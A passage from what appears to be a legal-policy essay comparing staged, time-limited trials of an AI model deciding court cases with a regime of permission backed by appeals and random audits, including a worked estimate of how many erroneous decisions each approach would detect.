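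*Time-limited trials* could produce the evidence that supporters of waiting ask for. In a first stage, the model would decide real cases in parallel with the judge, but nobody would see its results until her decision was final. This would be compatible with waiting because it would not affect any litigant. In a second stage, the judge would see the model's proposal in randomly chosen cases, after recording her own view. This stage would go further than Engel and colleagues recommend, because the model could influence real decisions before anyone had fully shown its alignment. It would be easier to defend if the model had passed the parallel stage, the parties knew about the trial, and the permission expired unless parliament renewed it.

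*Permission with appeal and audit* would bring the largest immediate benefits but expose the most people to undetected errors. Suppose a model influences 10,000 decisions a year and 500 of them depart from the law. If one in ten of those affected appeals, the higher courts see 50 of these cases and may take years to notice a pattern. A random audit of 300 decisions would find about 15 errors and reveal the problem much sooner, but it would not identify the people affected by the other 485. A legislator who chooses this policy should therefore decide beforehand what error rate would require the court to stop using the model and who would reopen the earlier cases.
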